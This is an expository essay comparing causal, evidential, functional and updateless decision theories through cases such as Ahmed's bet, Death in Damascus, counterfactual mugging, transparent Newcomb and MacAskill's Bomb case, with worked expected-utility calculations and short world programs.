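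Evidential versions of UDT can also require dividing by zero. In the probabilistic version that Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent conditions on the statement "My algorithm always follows policy *π*" and computes its expected utility. If the agent can deduce from its own code which policy it follows, the statement has probability zero for every other policy. The natural counterpart of the chicken rule would be to immediately take any act that has probability zero, but in the framework he considers, this may raise the probability of such acts only to an infinitesimal. An evidential version of FDT would have a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one in a footnote to the FDT paper, which would condition on the function's output, and explain that they lack a definition of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences.

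Soares and Fallenstein hope that a theory of logical uncertainty would help clarify these problems. Under such a theory, an agent could know its source code and the laws of logic but not yet know what the code returns, so it could assign positive probability to several policies. It could then condition on each of those policies, but only until it worked out which one it follows. It would also need some assurance that the resulting conditional probabilities reflected the effects of a policy, and not merely what following the policy would reveal about the agent.

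## A bet on whether the past has fixed your choice

The agent with the banknotes went wrong because it was certain of its own act. An agent can be unsure what it will do and still believe that the past has already fixed its choice. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed used that belief to construct a bet that he thinks refutes CDT. His draft paper *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the details.

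Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. But Suzie believes that the past determines everything she does. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, so nobody in her position ever wins or loses $10.

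The draft also gives a stricter version of P that does not mention causes or bets. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. "Determines" here means that she lowers it in every possible world with that past state and those laws.

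Let *p* be Suzie's probability that P is true. CDT uses the same *p* for both acts, because she cannot affect the world of 10 million BC. Bet 1 is then worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10, so CDT recommends Bet 1 whatever *p* is. EDT uses the probability of P conditional on each act. Bet 2 is then worth $1 and Bet 1 is worth −$1, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

The standard interpretation of CDT's "if" comes from the philosopher David Lewis. To work out what would happen if Suzie acted otherwise, we imagine a world that matches ours until just before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as one neuron firing against the laws of nature, and she acts differently. The distant past in that world is the same as in ours. Ahmed points out that she can win $10 on Bet 1 only in a world with a miracle. Taking Bet 1 therefore amounts to betting $1, at odds of ten to one, that the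 laws of nature will be broken, which she is certain will not happen.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and many causal theorists take both boxes there. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the bet on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, and that the causal theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. This was an informal poll, and some causal theorists have since accepted the equivalent of Bet 1 in a similar case. His other point seems stronger. Suzie only has to believe in *soft determinism*, the view that the past and the laws fix what people do and that people still choose freely. Plenty of sensible people hold that view, and it doesn't require belief in a supernatural predictor.

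Giving up determinism doesn't help much either. In another of Ahmed's examples, the laws are probabilistic, and a fact Q about the distant past has a 20% chance of being true given the first act and an 80% chance given the second. The first act wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT recommends the first act because it is $2 better either way, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second gain 20 cents.

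### How causal theorists reply

A causal theorist would like to hold fixed everything the agent cannot affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is impossible if the laws are deterministic. The past and the laws then together entail the act, so an agent that holds both fixed has no alternatives to compare.

According to Toby Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2019), a causal theorist has three options, each with a drawback. The first is to assume, against the evidence, that nothing has predetermined the present decision. The second is to give up the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. The third is to let outcomes the agent knows to be impossible count towards expected utility, which leads to Bet 1.

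James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, denies that Suzie faces a real decision. Each column of her table already settles which bet she takes, so in his view she is finding something out rather than choosing. He doesn't think determinism rules out choice in general. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can divide the possibilities into "rain" and "no rain", neither of which settles whether they carry it. Suzie can't do this because her payoffs depend on P.

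Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer that caring about P should not turn a choice into a non-choice. They also describe a case with three acts and three possible states of the world, in which each state rules out one act:

| | State P (rules out A) | State Q (rules out B) | State R (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
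| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts are possible in every state, so this is a real decision even by Joyce's standard. An agent that thinks P is likely and counts every cell will choose A to get the 100. But A is impossible in state P, so anyone who chooses A gets nothing. The case is hard for Joyce to answer because he can't dismiss it as not a real decision, and counting every cell would lead such an agent to choose A.

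Sandgren and Williamson propose *selective causal decision theory*. The agent first excludes any combination of act and state that it is certain would break a law of nature. For each act, it then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states and calculates causal expected utility as usual. In Ahmed's bet, the only remaining outcomes are −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so Suzie takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent excludes nothing and takes both boxes.

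The theory runs into difficulty just short of certainty. If Suzie is only 99% confident that the truth or falsity of P determines her bet, a strict version of the theory crosses out nothing and again recommends Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether to accept this or to set a threshold below 100%. EDT has no such jump at certainty. If P matches her act with probability *q*, whichever act she takes, Bet 2 is worth 11*q* − 10 dollars and Bet 1 is worth 10 − 11*q*, so Bet 2 is better whenever *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that the selective theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson hope.

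### Elga's proof

Adam Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a wide class can satisfy a causal theorist. In these theories, an act's value is its expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent gets by supposing that it performs the act. "Supposing" can be defined in any way, so the class includes EDT and most versions of CDT.

The proof uses two cases. In both, the agent either raises its hand or does not, and D is the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws holds. The agent's evidence makes D more likely than not.

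- In *Betting on the laws*, raising the hand asserts D and not raising it denies D. The agent cares only about being right, so it should raise its hand.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent gets an amount *M* if H is true and an amount *T* if it does not raise its hand. By the reasoning that supports two-boxing, it should not raise its hand, however large *M* is, because *T* is a bonus either way.

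Write *P*ᵣ for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand, and *P*ₙ for those on the supposition that it does not. Then

$$P_r(H) \;\ge\; P_r(D) \;>\; P_n(\text{not } D) \;\ge\; P_n(H)$$

The left-hand step holds because if the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true. The middle step is the verdict in Betting on the laws that raising the hand gives a better chance of being right. The right-hand step holds because if the agent does not raise its hand and H is true, D must be false. So H is more probable supposing the agent raises its hand than supposing it does not. If *M* is large enough compared with *T*, the theory will therefore recommend raising the hand in Newcomb on the past, contrary to the causal theorist's verdict.

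Elga is a causal theorist himself, and he does not say which assumption to give up. One option is Cian Dorr's view that in a deterministic world, if we had acted differently, the past would have been different but the laws would have been the same. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz notes that a version of CDT built on this view gives the answers Ahmed wants. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment instead has the agent evaluate each act assuming that the act is compatible with all the facts the agent's decision does not affect. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) questions whether a causal theorist must get the probabilities in both cases by subjunctive supposition from the same prior beliefs.

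EDT avoids the dilemma by rejecting the two-boxing verdict. FDT can do the same only if its graph makes H depend on the agent's output.

### What FDT and UDT recommend

The answers in this part are derived from the theories' definitions. FDT's answer depends on whether its graph for Ahmed's bet has an arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to the node for P.

- Without the arrow, P has the same probability *p* whichever output the agent supposes. Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead, as in CDT.
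- With the arrow, P is true if the output is "Bet 2" and false if it is "Bet 1". Bet 2 is worth $1 and Bet 1 is worth −$1, so the agent takes Bet 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, so their published theory does not settle which graph to use here. Their distinction between predictors and lesions could support either one. The arrangement of particles in 10 million BC contained no model of Suzie and is just one of the causes of her act, as the lesion is one of the causes of smoking. But to work out whether that arrangement leads to Bet 2, someone would have to trace the physics through her deliberation, and so compute her decision function. In this sense, as Sandgren and Williamson remark, determinism always puts an infallible predictor in the background.

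The case for the arrow is better, because P is defined by what the past leads Suzie to do. If her function had a different output, the same past state would lead to a different act, and P would have a different truth value. Suzie can suppose this without imagining any particle in a different place, just as one can suppose that a program returns something else without supposing that its source code is different.

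FDT might recommend a different choice if the bet were on the particles themselves. Suppose that Suzie will lower her hand if a certain electron was in state *s* in 10 million BC and raise it otherwise, and that she is betting on whether the electron was in that state. If she imagines her function returning "Bet 1", she has no obvious reason to imagine the electron in a different state. So FDT might recommend Bet 2 when the bet is on P and Bet 1 when it is on the electron, even if she knows that P is true exactly when the electron was in state *s*. CDT and EDT each treat the two bets alike.

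Soares and Levinstein (2017) face a similar choice of graph in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In their example, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. They admit that FDT can model this in several ways, but they prefer to make psychopathy depend on the output of the agent's algorithm, since a psychopath just is someone who would act in certain ways. The same reason supports an arrow to P.

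For UDT, we can write the bet as a world program:

```
def world():
    P = (S(X) == "Bet 2")
    if S(X) == "Bet 1":
        return 10 if P else -1
    return 1 if P else -10
```

The payoff is 1 supposing that *S* returns "Bet 2" and −1 supposing that it returns "Bet 1", so the agent takes Bet 2. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 agree because there is only one input. An agent that searches for proofs would also find short proofs of both payoffs.

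The first line of this program has the same role as the arrow in FDT, and whoever describes the problem has to write it. If P were written as a constant read from a record of the past, the agent would have to use its "mathematical intuition" to recognize that the constant always matches *S*(*X*). But a world program for a deterministic universe would normally start from an early state and run the physics forward, with *S* somewhere inside it. Evaluating P means running that same calculation, so P is already connected to *S*.

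This also changes what Suzie is uncertain about. If she knows her own program and input, and knows that they determine what she does, she can find out whether P is true by working out what her program returns, without learning anything more about 10 million BC.

### Death in Damascus

FDT's answer is clearer when someone has made a prediction. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting there. Yudkowsky and Soares set a version of it in a deterministic world. Death has observed the past state of the world in detail, predicted perfectly which city the agent will be in tomorrow, and written that city in an appointment book. The agent dies if it is in that city tomorrow. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

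The entry in the book depends on a model of the agent, so FDT's graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the entry. If the output is "stay", Death comes to Damascus and the agent gets nothing. If the output is "flee", Death goes to Aleppo and the agent gets −$1,000. The FDT agent dies either way, so it stays and saves $1,000. A UDT agent stays for the same reason, as does an EDT agent that isn't already certain it will flee.

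A CDT agent treats the entry as fixed. If it expects to stay, it thinks Death is in Damascus and prefers to flee, but once it expects to flee, it prefers to stay. Joyce proposes that the agent deliberate until it is indifferent. Let *d* be its probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying seems worth (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing seems worth *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *d* is 50.05%. If the agent then chooses at random with matching odds, using a method that Death can predict, it flees 49.95% of the time, wasting $1,000 each time it does.

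It also makes a much worse mistake. Suppose someone offers it, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death cannot predict. With the coin, it has a 50% chance of surviving. But it calculates that staying, fleeing, and following the coin are each worth $499,500 before the price of the coin, so it declines to buy, even though it knows that without the coin it will certainly die. An FDT agent values the coin at $499,499 after subtracting the price and the possible cost of fleeing, so it buys.

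Causal theorists can dispute how Joyce handles unstable choices, but Soares and Levinstein have a variant that does not depend on it. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or climb Mount Olympus. Surviving in either city is worth $1,000 and dying there is worth nothing. Dying on Olympus is worth $500 after expenses, because the agent gets to talk with the gods, but surviving there is worth −$1. In CDT's calculation, both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is, so the CDT agent goes to one of them and gets nothing. The FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets $500, so, as in Ahmed's bet, the act that looks worse in every column pays more.

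### Does the decision change the past?

A defender of FDT or UDT can deny that Suzie, by taking Bet 2, brings about something millions of years before her birth. If she takes Bet 2, P was true all along and did not become true when she decided. On this defence, her decision makes some outcomes inconsistent with her reasoning. If her reasoning leads to Bet 2, no consistent history contains both that reasoning and a past that led her to Bet 1. Ahmed defends EDT with a similar picture, in which choosing is less like reaching a fork in a road than like choosing between roads that were always separate.

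This is a good answer to the fatalist, who thinks deliberation is pointless because the past has already settled the result. The past settles Suzie's bet through her deliberation, so her reasons still affect what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT needs a similar defence, because a deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act, yet it chooses by imagining other acts. They argue that any principled objection to "controlling" the output of a function therefore applies equally to "controlling" a physical act.

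The parallel is not exact, since CDT does not have to reason from counterpossibles. In Ahmed's bet, however, this advantage does not help CDT, because Lewis's small miracle lets the agent count a $10 prize that it knows it cannot win.

But the defence is incomplete as a way of choosing. By Suzie's reasoning, winning $1 is inconsistent with taking Bet 1, just as losing $1 is inconsistent with taking Bet 2. To see that Bet 2 is better, she has to compare the payoffs of both bets, including the one she will not take, whose outcomes are ruled out by her actual choice. She still needs a way to reason from the false supposition that she takes that bet, so the problem of counterpossibles remains.

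The defence would also justify an act that FDT rejects. Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Refraining is then inconsistent with having the lesion, so if ruling out bad outcomes were enough to justify an act, the agent should refrain. FDT recommends smoking because the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision function. If the function had returned "refrain", someone with the lesion would have refrained, and the correlation would have failed. The correlation between P and Suzie's act cannot fail in this way.

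FDT therefore needs a claim about dependence as well as one about consistency. Ahmed needs only the claim about consistency, because an EDT agent takes Bet 2 once it sees that P is certain given Bet 2 and impossible given Bet 1. His bet counts against CDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

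## Paying after the evidence is in

FDT and EDT can agree on Ahmed's bet, but they differ when the agent observes something before it acts. An EDT agent updates on what it has seen and then picks the best act. An agent that follows FDT or UDT judges its response by the probabilities it had before the observation, so it may pay for a benefit it already knows it will not get.

### Counterfactual mugging

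Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the standard case. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. The coin has landed the first way, and Omega is asking for the $100.

Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if it refused. Such a contract would have made paying $100 cheaper than refusing. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. The coin is also deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying on the grounds that half of its copies in other branches of the universe are collecting $10,000. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for "only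 counterfactual benefit" is an example of winning.

Dai wrote the game as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In his version the agent has to pay on heads, rather than on tails as in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry. Here is the program, slightly rearranged.

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance = balance + 10000
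    elif S("heads") == "give $100":
        balance = balance - 100
    return balance
```

The agent's algorithm *S* has received the input "heads" and must return an output. The sums below assume that Omega never errs and that the agent cares only about its average balance.

| Output for "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
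| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT agent therefore pays, and Omega doesn't have to predict very accurately for this to be the better policy. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability *r* when the agent would pay and with probability *s* when the agent would refuse. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000*r* dollars on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*s*, so paying is better whenever *r* exceeds *s* by more than one percentage point.

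An agent that updates on heads gives tails a probability of zero, so it considers only the heads column of the table and compares paying $100 with paying nothing. This applies to both CDT and EDT. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box because its act is evidence about what the box contains. Here its act is evidence about what Omega would have done on tails, which no longer affects the agent's balance. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both theories as refusing and UDT as paying. FDT as published in 2017 also pays, given a graph with an arrow from the agent's output on "heads" to Omega's prediction. Choosing a whole policy instead of a single output makes no difference here, because nothing depends on the output for "tails", but it does matter when several copies of an agent receive different inputs.

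People's intuitions about the game depend on how it is presented. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment. That version is a weaker test, since even a CDT agent will pay if paying today makes a prize more likely tomorrow.

### Where the one-half comes from

The average of $5,050 gives each side of the coin a weight of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks why an agent that already knows how the coin landed should still use that weight when it decides.

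Dai answers this by starting from an agent's preferences about how a whole set of programs should run. If its preferences about one program are independent of what happens in another, we can represent them by a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each. The weight of one half is then part of a description of what the agent cares about. When the agent learns that the coin landed heads, it learns which run it is in, but it doesn't care any less about the other run. On this reading, the agent that pays isn't mistaken about the coin. It values money in a world that it knows is not its own, but this gives someone who doesn't share that concern no reason to pay.

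The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the rules of the game and is uncertain only about the coin. But Nesov's agent learned the rules and the result together. A thoroughly updateless agent would have to reason from before it knew either, and at that point it might also have considered a predictor who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse. If it gave the two predictors equal weight, the prizes would cancel and paying would just lose $100. So the advice to pay depends on how much of its knowledge the agent sets aside. Demski's doubt about whether a realistic agent has a single set of prior beliefs is serious here. The difficulty grows if a digit of some mathematical constant replaces the coin, because the agent must then disregard something it can prove.

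A symmetrical version of the game removes luck from the comparison. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time. A CDT agent treats Omega's prediction as settled, so it keeps its $100 on both sides and never receives the $10,000. Nobody can defend its refusal by blaming an unlucky coin flip, as they could in Nesov's original game, where an agent that pays on the losing side does end up poorer.

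### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates can still behave as if it learns. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent's best predictions match a Bayesian's. The score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour that came out, so zero is perfect and lower is worse.

Take the history "one red ball so far". Half of the possible orders begin with red, and in four-ninths of those the second ball is red too. If the agent answers *p* whenever it receives this history, the answer adds

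$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{4}{9}\log_2 p + \frac{5}{9}\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

to its expected score. This is highest when *p* is 4/9, the share of red balls left in the urn. The factor of one half is the prior probability of the history. A Bayesian would divide it out and Dai's agent leaves it in, but multiplying everything by a constant doesn't change which *p* is best. Orders that begin with white do not appear in the sum, because in those runs the program never calls *S* with this history.

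The agent that answers this way scores a total of about −7.98 in every run, including Dai's sample run, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the total is −log₂ 252. If it ignored the draws and always answered one half, it would score −10. So it gains as much from the evidence as a Bayesian would, without needing to know Bayes' rule. Dai suggests that it could get close to the best answers by brute force, generating random tables of histories and predictions and working out the average score of each.

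We can now see when updating is harmless. Write *f*(*x*) for the agent's response to the observation *x*, and *u* for its payoff. If the payoff after *x* depends only on the response to *x*, the expected utility of a policy is

$$EU(f) = \sum_x P(x)\, u(x, f(x))$$

and the agent can maximise each term separately, which is what an agent does when it updates. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after tails depends on the response to heads, so the terms are no longer separate. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes the boundary in similar terms. A theory like TDT, which updates, is suited to problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received. Updateless theories are also suited to problems where the payoff depends on what it would do given other inputs.

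One objection to FDT overlooks that a policy can respond to information. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to like avocado sandwiches more than hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that a theory that judges choices by prior expected utility would have them eat avocado. Demski replies in the comments that "eat whichever tasted better" has higher prior expected utility than "eat avocado regardless", and it leads to the hummus. MacAskill's other objections are harder to answer.

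### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares test FDT on Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only box B. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT condition on what they see. If they see $1,000,000 in box B, they take both boxes, because the two together hold $1,001,000. The predictor can work this out, so such agents usually find box B empty.

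An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave different outputs for the input "full". Let *q* be its probability that it would take both boxes if it saw box B empty.

- Output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Output "both boxes": 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The paper misprints the second total as "$110,00 + *q* · $990", scrambling its digits. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, because taking one box yields far more for every *q*. *q* should be 1, because the prediction concerns only the agent's response to a full box, and an agent that sees an empty one may as well take the $1,000. The totals are then $990,010 and $11,000.

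Strangely, most of the second sum comes from cases in which the box is empty, even though the agent sees a full box. FDT allows this because its formula (equation 4 in the paper) does not condition on the observation.

When Yudkowsky and Soares come to this example, however, they describe the agent as maximising a different quantity. With the missing bracket restored, it is

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\mathit{full})=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=\mathit{full})$$

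If "OBS = *full*" means the same here as in the CDT formula, the calculation excludes the cases with an empty box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, taking both is worth $1,001,000, and FDT takes both. The sums that follow in the paper include the empty box and agree with equation 4, so the extra term is evidently a mistake. A programmer who copied that line could build an agent that takes both boxes.

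Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box. The first is that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to take one box if they knew in advance that they would face the problem. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, the argument goes, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one were bound. The second is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing inside box B, although a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. The third, to which they give the most weight, is that agents who take one box nearly always find a million dollars in it.

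They also compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would refuse to pay once in the city, because it would gain nothing by paying, so the driver leaves it to die. The transparent-box problem has the same structure, yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that such intuitions depend on framing, and suggest that moral feeling may be one cause. But if people pay the driver because they owe her their lives, they have an ordinary reason to pay that arises after the rescue. Nobody is owed anything for filling box B, so the comparison may support one-boxing less than it seems to.

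### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main example has the same structure and much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would choose Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face a predictor again.

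CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. To see why, let *L* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars.

- Output "Left": the bomb is there only if the predictor erred, so the expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *L*.
- Output "Right": the expected loss is almost exactly $100.

FDT recommends Left unless the agent's loss from burning, *L*, is more than $10²⁶, in which case it recommends Right. To save $100, people accept much larger risks of a horrible death than the risk in Left, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop, so MacAskill is right about what FDT recommends for ordinary preferences.

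A commenter on the critique points out that the story is ambiguous about whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction was about a different input. The agent can then take Left when Left is empty and Right when it sees a bomb, which is consistent with FDT. The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor simulated the agent's response to the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the note, which is informative only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on finding it.

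MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which is that an agent certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle in the Bomb case, in the transparent boxes case, where the violation costs the agent $1,000, and in counterfactual mugging, where it costs $100. A defender of FDT could answer that no good Bayesian is completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that he could state a similar principle for agents that are nearly certain, and this seems right.

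*Pragmatic FDT* argues that examples with such lopsided stakes tempt people to play safe and so obscure the intuition being tested. The objection has some merit, since the trade is the same one that Yudkowsky and Soares accept for $1,000. But a theory of rational choice should also hold when the stakes are high, and the Bomb case shows clearly what FDT's supporters have accepted.

### Other losing branches

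The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he describes a blackmailer who will ruin someone unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT advises the victim to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz argues that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who already faces the threat, and he calls the advice insane.

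He also uses the case to show that FDT does not evaluate acts in the usual sense. Refusing scores well because, if the agent's function returned "refuse", there would probably be no blackmail and so nothing to refuse. FDT therefore credits the act with the benefits of situations in which nobody performs it. Its conditionals have to be about the function's output, because "If the agent refused, it would not have been blackmailed" hardly makes sense as a claim about the act of refusing.

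*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a long Substack post attacking the theory, gives another example of this pattern. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time, and she wakes you only if she predicts you would. You have now been awake for thirty years. Under FDT, you should cut off your leg if waking is worth much more to you than the leg. The post objects that this cannot make you any more likely to be awake, since you are awake already.

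Schwarz's *Procreation* case has no predictor. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. That depends on whom one counts. In a family that follows CDT, the first man to face the choice has a good life and no descendants, while a family that follows FDT has many generations of miserable people who are all glad to exist. An agent that updates on its own existence has no reason to care about this difference.

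All these cases challenge the claim that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz separates two ways of comparing agents. If we compare them in the same situation, the CDT agent does better every time, because it pays the dollar and avoids ruin, or it sees a full box and leaves with $1,001,000. If we also count which situations the agents get into, FDT agents often do better. He allows that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer choosing which decision rule to build into an agent so that it does well over its lifetime, but he doesn't think it tells us which act is right.

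Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on what she will meet, and that in a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on what an agent does or would do and not on the theory it uses to decide. This restriction excludes MacAskill's example. It less clearly excludes one from Bentham's Bulldog, in which a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because this predictor also rewards a predicted act. An updateless agent can take such a predictor into account, but its choice in Newcomb's problem then depends on how likely it thinks each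 kind of predictor is.

Schwarz suggests that the engineer could instead keep CDT and change what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer under CDT, and anyone who can predict this will leave it alone. Such an agent still takes both transparent boxes, but Schwarz points out that situations like that practically never arise. This is a serious engineering alternative, but an agent that enjoys revenge will also seek it where there is no blackmailer to deter.

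### What the replies defend

Demski replies to the Bomb case that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected utility according to the agent's prior. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything that procedure might produce. Out of a trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100.

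This is a good defence of building such an agent, but an incomplete defence of the act. Defenders sometimes compare the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. But the gambler can't take back the bet, while the agent can still take the other box. Showing that it shouldn't requires the further premise that a rational act is whatever the best policy prescribes, which MacAskill denies.

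*Pragmatic FDT* recasts the Bomb case as a game between a company and a ransomware gang. The gang can encrypt the company's data and demand $100, but it loses money if the company refuses, so it first predicts what the company will do. A company known to refuse is almost never attacked. The gang predicts wrongly once in a trillion trillion times, and the company then suffers a large loss because it sticks to its policy. The post says that "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and that the word "rational" does not settle which of them is correct. This dispute did not begin with FDT, since game theorists have long argued over whether a player should carry out a threat or promise when doing so no longer benefits the player. The analogy explains why the policy is worth having, but it adds no reason to follow the policy once the data is encrypted. The dead predictor in MacAskill's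 story also lacks the gang's motive for caring about refusals.

The argument from commitment has the same limit. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse blackmail if it can do so in time. It might also make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, which would cover situations it never foresaw, including a visit from Omega. But a CDT agent has reason to make such a commitment only because of its effect on later predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would choose to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. If the predictor ran her simulation before the agent made its commitment, CDT gives the agent no reason to extend the commitment to her prediction. FDT and UDT cover that prediction too. The argument from commitment therefore supports only the part of their recommendations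 that a CDT agent would bind itself to follow.

Another defence is that taking Left is a way of cooperating with one's earlier self. The agent made a plan, or would have made it, and follows that plan even though doing so now leaves the agent worse off. Unlike the argument from commitment, this defence gives the agent a reason that still applies in front of the bomb. But it does so by adding loyalty to the things the agent cares about. If the agent values loyalty to a plan more than its own life, taking Left has the highest payoff and satisfies *Guaranteed Payoffs*. CDT would recommend the same act to an agent with those values, much as it recommends refusal to Schwarz's proud victim. An agent that cares only about staying alive and saving money still has no reason to take Left.

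Only one of the common replies defends taking Left by the standards the agent already has. If the predictor works by simulation, an agent that sees a bomb may be the simulated one. Among agents disposed to take Left, nearly all who see a bomb are simulations, because the real ones almost always find Left empty. An agent that takes this into account isn't certain what state the world is in, so *Guaranteed Payoffs* doesn't apply to it, and its choice may save $100 for the person outside the simulation.

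In response to a blackmail version of this argument, Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, and that a selfish simulation would not care about the person outside. The last point depends on what the agent values. Dai's utility function takes whole histories of programs and has no way to mark one of them as "me". That is a gap in the theory for humans, who usually care which one they are, but it is less of a problem for an artificial agent, whose designer need not give it selfish preferences. The argument also fails if the predictor can forecast accurately without creating anyone who might wonder whether they are the simulation.

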